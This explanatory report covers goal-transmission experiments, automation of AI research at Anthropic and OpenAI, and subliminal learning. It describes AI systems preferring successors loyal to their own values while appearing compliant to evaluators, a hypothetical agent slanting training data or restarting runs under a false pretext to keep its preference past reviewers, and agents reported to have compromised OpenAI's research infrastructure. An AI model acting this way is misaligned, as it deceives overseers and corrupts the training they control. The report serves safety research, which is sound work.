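# Matching goal-transmission experiments to the work AI companies delegate to research agents

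## What is a goal-transmission experiment, and why do the model's permissions matter?

A goal-transmission experiment tests whether one AI model can pass its goals or dispositions to another model that it helps to train. AI systems increasingly help to build the next version of themselves, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If a model that writes training data or scores answers has an unwanted tendency, it might turn up in the next model, and then in the one after that.

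The predecessor is the model that does the research or training work, and the successor is the model that results from that work. The predecessor may be an earlier version of the successor or an unrelated model.

### A plain example

Suppose a researcher trains a chatbot to prefer trains to planes. On a long list of travel questions where either would be a sensible answer, it recommends the train 80% of the time. This preference is harmless and easy to measure. The researcher then has the chatbot help fine-tune a second one by writing sample answers for it to learn from. Finally, the researcher asks the second chatbot the same travel questions.

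Goal transmission has occurred if the second chatbot favours trains because of the first one's work. The term covers goals in the strict sense, meaning outcomes a model works towards, and looser dispositions such as a preference for trains.

The word "because" needs a comparison behind it. The second chatbot might recommend trains fairly often whoever had helped to train it, since plenty of people on the internet praise European railways. So the researcher runs the same procedure again with a predecessor that lacks the preference, which yields a control successor. Say the control successor recommends the train 30% of the time and the real successor 55%. The transmission rate is the share of the gap between predecessor and control successor that the successor closes:

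transmission rate = (successor − control successor) / (predecessor − control successor) = (55 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.5

A rate of 0 means the predecessor's preference made no difference, and a rate of 1 means the successor ended up preferring trains as strongly as the predecessor did.

In this example the preference travelled through the sample answers. A transmission channel is a route by which the predecessor can affect what the successor learns. The four broad kinds are data, grading, code and the choice of training runs. Which channels are open depends on the predecessor's affordances, the things it is both permitted and technically able to do. A predecessor that is permitted to edit the dataset but has no write access to the folder lacks that affordance. So does one that has write access but has been told to leave the folder alone, although it could still edit the dataset if it disobeyed.

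### What a helper can influence at each stage of training

Developers build a language model in stages, and a helper model could affect the result differently at each.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers an enormous body of text and the network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). A helper could write synthetic documents to add to this text, or write the filter that selects which web pages to keep. A few hundred documents in favour of trains would probably have little effect among trillions of words, but a filter is applied to every page, so even a slight bias in it could shift the whole mixture.

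The pretrained model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples of requests with good replies. A helper could write the requests, write the replies or pick the best reply from several. This is the most obvious channel because these datasets are far smaller than the pretraining text and the successor learns to imitate them directly.

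In reinforcement learning, the successor writes its own answers instead of copying example replies. A grader (a model or a program) scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader often works from a rubric, a list of criteria. A helper might act as the grader, draft the rubric or invent the tasks. If the railway chatbot were the grader and gave train itineraries slightly higher marks than equally good flight itineraries, the successor could come to favour trains over many rounds without reading anything the predecessor wrote. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make up most of what developers call post-training.

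Evaluation means testing a finished or half-finished model. It doesn't change the model's parameters, but developers use the results to choose which version goes forward. If ten training runs differ only in their random starting points, some of the resulting models may by chance like trains a little more than others. A helper that chooses among them can favour the models that share its own taste, without changing any of them.

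At release, people decide whether to put the successor into use and under what limits. A helper that drafts the summary of test results can influence that decision, but it can no longer change what the successor has learned. It could still affect what the next model learns if the developer trains that model on conversations with the successor.

An agent with permission to edit the training code can in principle reach every other channel, because that code loads the data, calls the grader and saves the versions of the model.

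*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes how little researchers understand about how a sequence of training stages shapes a model's final values. This limits what a one-stage experiment can establish. If a successor shows a transmission rate of 0.5 straight after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning might then remove the preference or strengthen it.

### Ability, inclination and accident

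People who discuss goal transmission often confuse three questions: whether a model can pass on a goal, whether it would try to, and whether a trait can be passed on without anything in the predecessor aiming for it.

Ability is the simplest to test. The experimenter tells the predecessor to make the successor like trains, perhaps adding that reviewers must not notice, and measures the transmission rate. A high rate shows what the model can achieve with the affordances it had, but not whether any model would do this unasked.

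An experimenter can test inclination by giving the predecessor an ordinary job and an opportunity to pass on its goals, without mentioning that possibility. A simpler method is to describe a situation and ask the model what it would choose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a question of this type, in which the model has to design its successor's training. It must choose between techniques that make the successor adopt the developers' goals and techniques that make the successor loyal to the model's own values while appearing compliant to evaluators.

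*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) has the most detailed results of this kind. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five openly available models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to when a model uses it. Different versions of each model learned that "I" refers to the model's weights (the file of trained parameters), the single running process, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences. The dialogues stated no wishes and made no value judgements. Hao and Ho then described a more capable successor and asked each model how to configure it. In 96% of answers, the original models chose a successor that follows the human operator. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41% to 46% of answers, and in 43% to 48% they chose to have the successor trained as their own continuation. The versions that identified with their weights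 or their running process, neither of which a successor can inherit, still chose a successor that follows the operator in about 85% of answers.

A second scenario let the models adjust a successor's training data. The data held six equal groups of demonstrations, each teaching a different idea of what "I" means, and the model could leave the shares equal or raise one group to half the total. The fine-tuned versions raised the group that matched their own self-conception in 67% to 88% of answers. The original models, which had no installed self-conception, raised some group in 67% of answers. So the models were already willing to change the mixture before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning steered them toward a particular group.

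All of these are forced choices about imaginary successors. Hao and Ho trained no successor, gave the models no tools, and say that they measured stated preferences rather than attempted actions. The scenarios also start by giving the model considerable authority to decide how to configure the successor or mix its data. A model that would use that authority to favour itself may never be given it.

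Other tests are closer to ordinary work. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) lists "Successor System Manipulation" among seven categories of risk. Its scenarios offer no menu of options, so the model must come up with its own course of action, and separate rubrics score its answer and its reasoning. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in which the model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company. Its tasks include generating synthetic data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the scenarios vary whether the model under development is a version of the assistant itself. These tests study sabotage of safety research, which overlaps with goal transmission but differs from it because a model can ruin a training run without leaving any of its own goals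 in the result.

A model can also pass on a goal by accident, without any inclination to do so. If the railway chatbot has to write 500 holiday itineraries as sample answers, it will fill them with trains, because that is how it answers travel questions. A person who read the itineraries could see the pattern and correct it. Subliminal learning is harder to spot, because a student model sometimes picks up a trait from a teacher's output that never mentions it, such as a fondness for cats from lists of numbers. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters.

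Keeping these questions separate changes how one reads a result. If a test of inclination finds a transmission rate of zero, the predecessor may not have tried to pass on its goal, or it may have tried and failed. The experimenter can tell which only from a record of its actions. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because habit could produce it as easily as intent. In a test of ability, a rate of zero may mean only that the experimenter had closed the channel the predecessor needed.

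### Epoch AI's task list and automation levels

Judging whether an experiment resembles real practice requires a way to describe the work companies delegate. The most useful one so far comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), a proposal by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, but the tasks it lists for computer research scientists, such as analysing problems to develop hardware and software solutions, are too broad to help here. Denain, Kwon and Ho therefore listed more than 60 tasks specific to AI companies and sorted them into six categories. Envisioning's glossary entry on the proposal, *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), lists the categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each category divides further. "Run", for instance,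 covers monitoring training runs, keeping the computing clusters healthy, and keeping the public service stable.

Each task also has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic has adopted the scale for its own reporting and calls the rating Automation Level (AL).

| Level | Label | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing |
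| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, and the work itself stays the same |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close human direction; the person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task end to end from a high-level request; the person supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs |
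| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic interprets the top level more strictly. According to the newspaper Mint, a system at AL5 would identify a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. A task on which somebody glances at a weekly summary could therefore count as AL5 under Epoch AI's wording but not under Anthropic's. By its own count, Anthropic had 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5.

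The ratings in the original proposal are the opinions of Denain, Kwon and Ho, who call them "quite subjective". For goal transmission, the boundary between AL3 and AL4 deserves the most attention. At AL3 a person handles each piece of work before it becomes part of the whole, while at AL4 the person may see little besides the finished output. Whether a slanted dataset gets through at AL4 depends on how carefully that person reads before approving it.

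The scale measures how a person and a model divide a task, but not what the task's output is used for. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development and decided against it, partly because a task like writing code for experiments would recur at every stage. That is reasonable for tracking automation, but a reader can't tell from a rating of AL4 for experiment code whether the code selects pretraining text, runs the grader or draws charts. Matching an experiment to a company therefore also requires a delegation profile, which records, for each step in training a model, whether an agent does it, an agent does it and a person checks it, or a person does it.

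### One model, two settings

Return to the railway chatbot and give it two different jobs.

In the first job, the predecessor writes all 10,000 examples for the successor's fine-tuning, following a short instruction to cover a broad range of everyday requests. A person looks over a sample and approves the set. Perhaps 300 of the examples concern travel, and about 240 of those recommend trains, since the predecessor recommends trains 80% of the time. The successor has no other fine-tuning data on travel, so it will probably learn to recommend trains much more often than the control successor does, even if the predecessor doesn't plan this. The experimenter then reports substantial transmission.

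In the second job, people have written the 10,000 examples and the predecessor only fixes bugs in the training code. If the program crashes on examples over a certain length, for instance, the predecessor writes a patch that cuts them short, and a person reads and approves it. A predecessor with no views on railways would very likely write much the same patch. The successor and the control successor would then learn from identical data, and the experimenter would report a transmission rate near zero.

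Both jobs use the same model, with the same preference at the same strength. Both could also be rated AL4, because in each the model does most of the task from a high-level request and a person approves the output. The results are opposite because the model's channel in the first job is the data itself, while in the second the model can affect the data only indirectly, through a few lines of code.

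Even the second result covers only accidental transmission, and it could change if the predecessor were trying to pass on its goal. The predecessor could fix the crash by dropping the long examples instead of shortening them. If the long examples happened to be flight itineraries with several connections, the remaining data would lean towards trains. The predecessor would need read access to the dataset to know this, and the reviewer would have to miss it in a patch that looks sensible. Experimenters therefore need to decide and report whether a bug-fixing agent can read the training data before anyone can apply the result to a company.

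## How much AI research do companies report handing to agents?

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of their research work AI agents do. Public benchmarks cannot show this, as Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself*. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. These scores show that a model could rerun a colleague's experiment, but not whether AI companies give models that work.

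Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own records, and the companies choose what to count. Anthropic rates to what extent AI leads the work, while OpenAI reports how long its agents run and how much text they produce.

### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September Anthropic introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own research and development. By this measure Claude, Anthropic's family of models, led 26% of the work in August 2026 (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report by Soni, gives the starting point for AL4 as 1% in March.

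Subtracting the first figure from the second shows that more than 64% of the work was at AL3, so most of Anthropic's research was still under close human direction. An experiment in which the predecessor builds a whole dataset from a one-line request resembles at most 26% of the work, and perhaps only a small part of that 26%.

The index's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months has led people to extrapolate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Such projections call for caution, partly because the index sorts work into levels, so a small improvement in agents can move a lot of work up a level at once. Suppose that in February agents could do 25 of a company's 100 tasks except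 for one awkward step, such as setting up the computing cluster, where a person repeatedly had to help. All 25 would count as AL3. If the next model handles that step, all 25 move to AL4 and the index rises by 25 points, although agents have improved only a little at each task. The next 25 tasks might need a much larger improvement.

The number's reliability also depends on how it was measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation. Anthropic's own models then did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

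A model that rates projects only from their records could give agents too much credit even if it isn't biased in their favor, because agents leave a written trace of nearly everything they do, while a person may make the decisive choice in conversation. The model could conclude that an agent led a project when a researcher had chosen the approach and rejected two earlier ones. It could also give agents too little credit if staff write up an agent's work as their own. Anthropic could estimate both errors by asking the people on a random sample of projects to rate them separately, and outsiders could check the sample.

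Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measures like this one. It also expects the numbers to change if AI companies coordinate to slow development. The August figures were collected without such coordination.

The same post also reports on the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power spent on research that AI itself was driving. Soni notes that Anthropic calls these figures conservative, because if work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability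 work. The difference matters for goal transmission because safety research often involves training and testing how a model behaves. If agents do relatively more of that research, they may work more directly on a successor's dispositions than the overall 26% suggests. However, a share of computing power doesn't show whether the agents were training models that Anthropic would later release or small test models that it would discard.

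### OpenAI's agent hours and tokens

OpenAI had published its own account eleven days earlier, in *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The comparison covers everyone in the organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff. OpenAI's records capture most but not all use of coding agents.

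Agents account for about three quarters of the combined hours (3.1 out of 4.1), but their share of the research could be smaller or larger. Suppose a researcher runs four agents at once for six hours each, which makes 24 agent-hours, or three agent-workdays. If all four tried different fixes for the same bug and the researcher kept only one, the ratio of agent to human workdays would be 3 to 1 on a day when agents produced one useful patch. An agent can also finish in an hour what would take a person all day, in which case the ratio understates its contribution. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, counting the subagents that other agents start, so parallel work probably makes up a substantial part of the total.

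Use is also very uneven. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing per day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A minority of heavy users may therefore account for much of the agents' running time, and very few researchers may have working days that match the 3.1 figure.

OpenAI's second measure sorts the tokens its coding agents used into Epoch AI's six categories of research work, which makes it more useful for judging which transmission channels are open. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Every category grew from January to August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output.

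Other evidence from inside OpenAI suggests that researchers are getting more technical help from agents and less from colleagues. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that they moved to.

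This pattern suggests that OpenAI's agents were closer to the code channel than to decisions about what to train. But tokens measure the length of the work, and a short text can matter more than a long one. A 400-token rubric for grading the successor's answers might affect every round of reinforcement learning, while a 20,000-token program that moves files between two clusters might have no effect on what the successor learns. An agent could also use a single sentence to recommend which of ten models to develop further. A low token count for planning is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities, but it would also be consistent with a company asking agents for many brief recommendations and usually following them.

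The "build" category has a related problem, because Epoch AI's definition includes both code and datasets. That grouping is sensible for tracking automation, but it combines datasets, the most direct channel for goal transmission, with code that may have no effect on the successor's behaviour.

OpenAI also says that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition leaves open whether the tasks involve the data, grading or code behind the next model.

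### Checks by outside reviewers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, has examined Anthropic's evidence twice. The first time, in May 2026, it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6.

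METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the overly coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR further objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

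METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It said that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report drew substantially on material outsiders could not see, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster progress.

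In the second, much more extensive examination, METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 staff between 12 August and 29 October. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration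 came from the use of AI, also with a good deal of uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This agrees with the index, where most of the work was at AL3. The agreement carries some weight because METR saw records that the public cannot, but it isn't fully independent, since some of the evidence again comes from Anthropic's staff.

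In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

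That second effect can be large. Suppose researchers' own work takes up half of a project's time and waiting for training runs takes up the other half. If AI makes the researchers 12 times as fast, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its former time, or about 54%. The project finishes less than twice as fast, even though the researchers report their own speedup accurately.

Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much faster staff must work for a company's progress to double. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it was observing, when staff reported becoming about four times as productive. Redwood Research was very sceptical of this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guessed that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. METR's later figures, a self-reported factor of 12 alongside an estimated doubling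 of progress, fall between the two, but they can't settle the dispute because the 12 comes from the polls.

Some of the errors in Anthropic's reporting have made AI look less useful. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company that sells AI has an interest in showing that its models do valuable work, but also in showing that they remain below the level at which its own safety policy would require more precautions, so a reader can't correct for self-reporting simply by marking every figure down.

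Anthropic also had the right to redact the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this by saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap. That may well be right, but it leaves a gap for anyone designing a goal-transmission experiment, who needs to know which steps agents have taken over. Those steps are likely to be among the things driving the speed-up.

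### Better measures and other developers

Two research groups had already argued for fuller and more systematic data. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that almost all information about the automation of AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It considers the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring or forecasting automation, and recommends collecting the available indicators more systematically and developing new ones.

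*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. It argues that benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice and miss wider effects, such as whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety or outpaces people's ability to oversee it. One proposed metric is the capital share of research spending. A laboratory that spends $40 million on staff and $60 million on computing has a capital share of 60%. Replacing researchers with agents would raise that share, but so would buying a larger cluster for the same researchers, so it should be read alongside other metrics. The paper also suggests tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert human oversight.

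Data on how researchers spend their time would be particularly useful for interpreting an automation index. As agents lead more of the work, the index would rise by the same amount whether researchers spend the hours they save reading the agents' output or starting more agents. In the first case, they may have a good chance of catching a slanted dataset. In the second, a dataset may get only a quick glance before someone approves it.

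The September disclosures supply parts of this programme. Anthropic's division of computing power between safety and capability bears on whether safety research is keeping up, and OpenAI's figures for agent use per researcher would help to calculate a capital share. Soni also reports that on 16 September OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour and released the first six. Other recent disclosures have little to do with delegation. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, for example, reports how well the company's models predict text, which tracks the quality of pretraining but doesn't show whether people or agents did the work.

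METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, states that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used AI internally. But METR's access doesn't give experimenters public figures to work from, and Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 3.1 can't safely be used as estimates for Google, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek. Companies differ in their tools, their security rules and how freely they let staff run agents, so their delegation profiles could differ even if their models were equally capable.

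### Why a share of work is not a list of permissions

Even an accurate share of work would be hard to interpret, because agents change what work a company does. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure for this reason. If a team with 100 tasks, all led by people, gives cheap agents 35 new tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, such as rerunning old experiments with slightly different settings, agents then lead 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%. People still lead the original 100 tasks, and the agents have gained no influence over them.

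The opposite can happen too. A team might hand over only one task in 100, but that task might be choosing the examples for fine-tuning. Its index would be 1%, even though the agent would have the most direct way to pass goals to the successor.

Permissions can also differ between two agents that do the same task at the same level. A rating of AL4 doesn't specify what the agent can change before a person approves the output, or what the approval covers. These invented examples would all fit the description of AL4:

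| Task the agent leads | Narrow permissions | Broad permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Build a fine-tuning dataset | Saves a draft in a separate folder; a person reads it and copies it into training | Writes directly to the folder that training uses; a person approves a summary |
| Monitor a training run | Reads the logs and alerts a researcher | Can stop the run and restart it from an earlier saved version; a person reviews the log |
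| Compare finished models | Reports test scores for all ten; a person chooses one | Discards seven as weak; a person chooses from the other three |
| Prepare a training run | Writes the settings file; a person starts the run | Starts the run within a budget that a person has approved |

OpenAI reports notable growth in run monitoring, the second row, but a count of tokens would put monitoring agents with different powers in the same category. An agent that only reads logs can affect the successor by raising or withholding an alert, while an agent that can restart the run can influence which version of the model continues. If the railway chatbot could restart the run, it could notice that the successor was losing interest in trains and go back to an earlier version, perhaps citing a small irregularity in the training error as the reason.

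Approval can be stricter or looser than the rating implies. A person may approve the data without reviewing the code, or approve a training run without seeing its data. In the first case, an agent could still change which examples the successor sees by editing the code after the data passes review. To know which channels an agent could still use, one would need a list of the approvals and what the reviewer checks for each.

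Permissions can change much faster than a published index. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran isolated software environments for training, then restored it with considerable extra restrictions. On 7 August it added further restrictions for its Astra model because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, OpenAI's computing allocation for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. Its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

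The total amount of reinforcement learning in those figures stayed nearly level, while the rules for one class of model changed sharply. An annual or even quarterly figure for the share of work would probably not have shown the change in rules. An experimenter who bases a test on OpenAI's practice in the summer of 2026 has to say whether the predecessor's permissions match those in force before 20 July, after 7 August, or in between.

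## Who writes and selects the next model's training data?

AI companies use language models to write some of the training data for later models. Forethought's essay *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes a common way of doing this. A company runs its current model on problems with checkable answers and keeps the answers or reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before it answers) from successful attempts. It then adds them to a later model's pretraining data, or to the examples that prepare that model for reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks almost all current models probably learn from some kind of synthetic data, but it gives no figures for individual companies.

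Models can write other kinds of training data too. For *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) wanted thousands of documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. They wrote a template and lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, 8 document types and 7 styles of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, then wrote documents from random combinations. For a second dataset, one model played a user asking about an animal and another wrote a compassionate reply. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) also had a model write the requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,100 training prompts for each of 12 combinations of topic and task.

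Preparing training data involves choosing prompts, writing responses, filtering the results and deciding how much of each dataset goes into training. If the railway chatbot from the earlier example only writes responses, it can favour trains in its answers to the travel questions it receives. If it also chooses the prompts, it can raise the share of travel questions from 3% to 9%. If it filters the results, it can discard good flight itineraries that someone else wrote. If it sets the mixture, it can triple the weight of a pro-train dataset that it never edited.

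There is much less public evidence about who makes these choices at AI companies. Forethought doesn't discuss who picks the problems or the filter, and OpenAI counts tokens for datasets and code in the same category. An experimenter can have some confidence that models write worked solutions for their successors, but can only assume that agents control the prompts, filters and data mixture.

The choice of model to write the training documents matters even when people control the prompts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave identical templates to three models and trained a separate successor on each set of documents. On their test of compassionate reasoning, the successor trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's documents scored 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. They trained only one successor per writer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the answers, so part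 of its lead could come from giving higher scores to text in its own style.

### Subliminal learning

A reader may be unable to see what one writer's data will teach that another's won't. The clearest case is subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through output that never mentions it. The teacher corresponds to the predecessor and the student to the successor. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated the effect in five steps:

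1. They instructed a model to love owls, which made it the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to write sequences of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. They discarded every response that broke a strict format, so that only numbers remained.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers, without the instruction about owls.
5. They asked this student many versions of the question "What's your favourite animal?" and compared it with a control student, which had learned from numbers written by the original model.

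The final version of the study was published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. If the teacher named its favourite every time, the transmission rate would be about (60 − 12) / (100 − 12), or 0.55.

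The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning about maths problems. Teachers with harmful tendencies also passed them on through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither their manual checks nor their checks with language models reliably found signs of the traits.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens. In outline, suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that training changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ_T. The student then takes one small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, with squared error as the measure of how far off it is. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on those inputs changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately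 J Δ_T. Gradient descent, the standard training method, converts this difference back into a change of parameters using the same matrix, so the student's step is

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher whenever training has changed the teacher's outputs on those inputs at all, whatever the inputs are about.

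A model with two parameters, u and v, shows why the shared start matters. Both parameters start at 0. The model's preference for owls is u, and the number it writes on request is u + v. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises u to 1, which also changes its number from 0 to 1. When a student with the same start is trained to write a larger number, gradient descent raises u and v equally, perhaps to 0.25 each after one step, so its preference for owls increases slightly. If a second student's number is v − u, the same training raises v and lowers u, so its preference for owls decreases. A model with a different random start resembles the second student because its parameters connect numbers and owls in some other way, and the theorem no longer predicts which way its preference will move.

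The theorem covers a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory doesn't guarantee the same agreement at later steps, but reports evidence that it lasts in a small handwritten-digit classifier. For language models, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They found that a single steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations, accounts for the effect. The instruction to love owls acts much like such a vector, and fine-tuning on numbers the teacher generated moves the student's activations in the same direction.

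### How often does a successor share its predecessor's starting model?

In the original experiments, numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a partly trained model). If so, two commercial models with different names had a similar enough starting point for subliminal learning.

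One such pair doesn't establish how common this is. A successor will share its predecessor's starting point if the developer keeps the pretrained model and repeats only the post-training, or if it collects reasoning traces from a model and then retrains the original pretrained version on them. A new pretraining run or a change in the model's size would normally give the successor a different starting point. Product names don't show which of these happened.

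Recent evidence suggests that a shared start makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number sequences, mostly using Pythia, a family of small open models built for research. They counted the students that preferred the target animal more than any control student did, and measured how far each of these exceeded its own matched control.

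| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

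The gains in the last column exclude every student that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the gain from a typical run. Many of the strongest results across different Pythia models also came from prolonged training that damaged the student's general command of language. Blank and colleagues, by contrast, found no transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. These findings are compatible because Tang and colleagues tried many training settings and looked for unusually successful students, which can reveal effects too weak or rare for an ordinary comparison to detect.

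Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small Pythia model with a basic form of gradient descent. This counts against the suggestion that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters.

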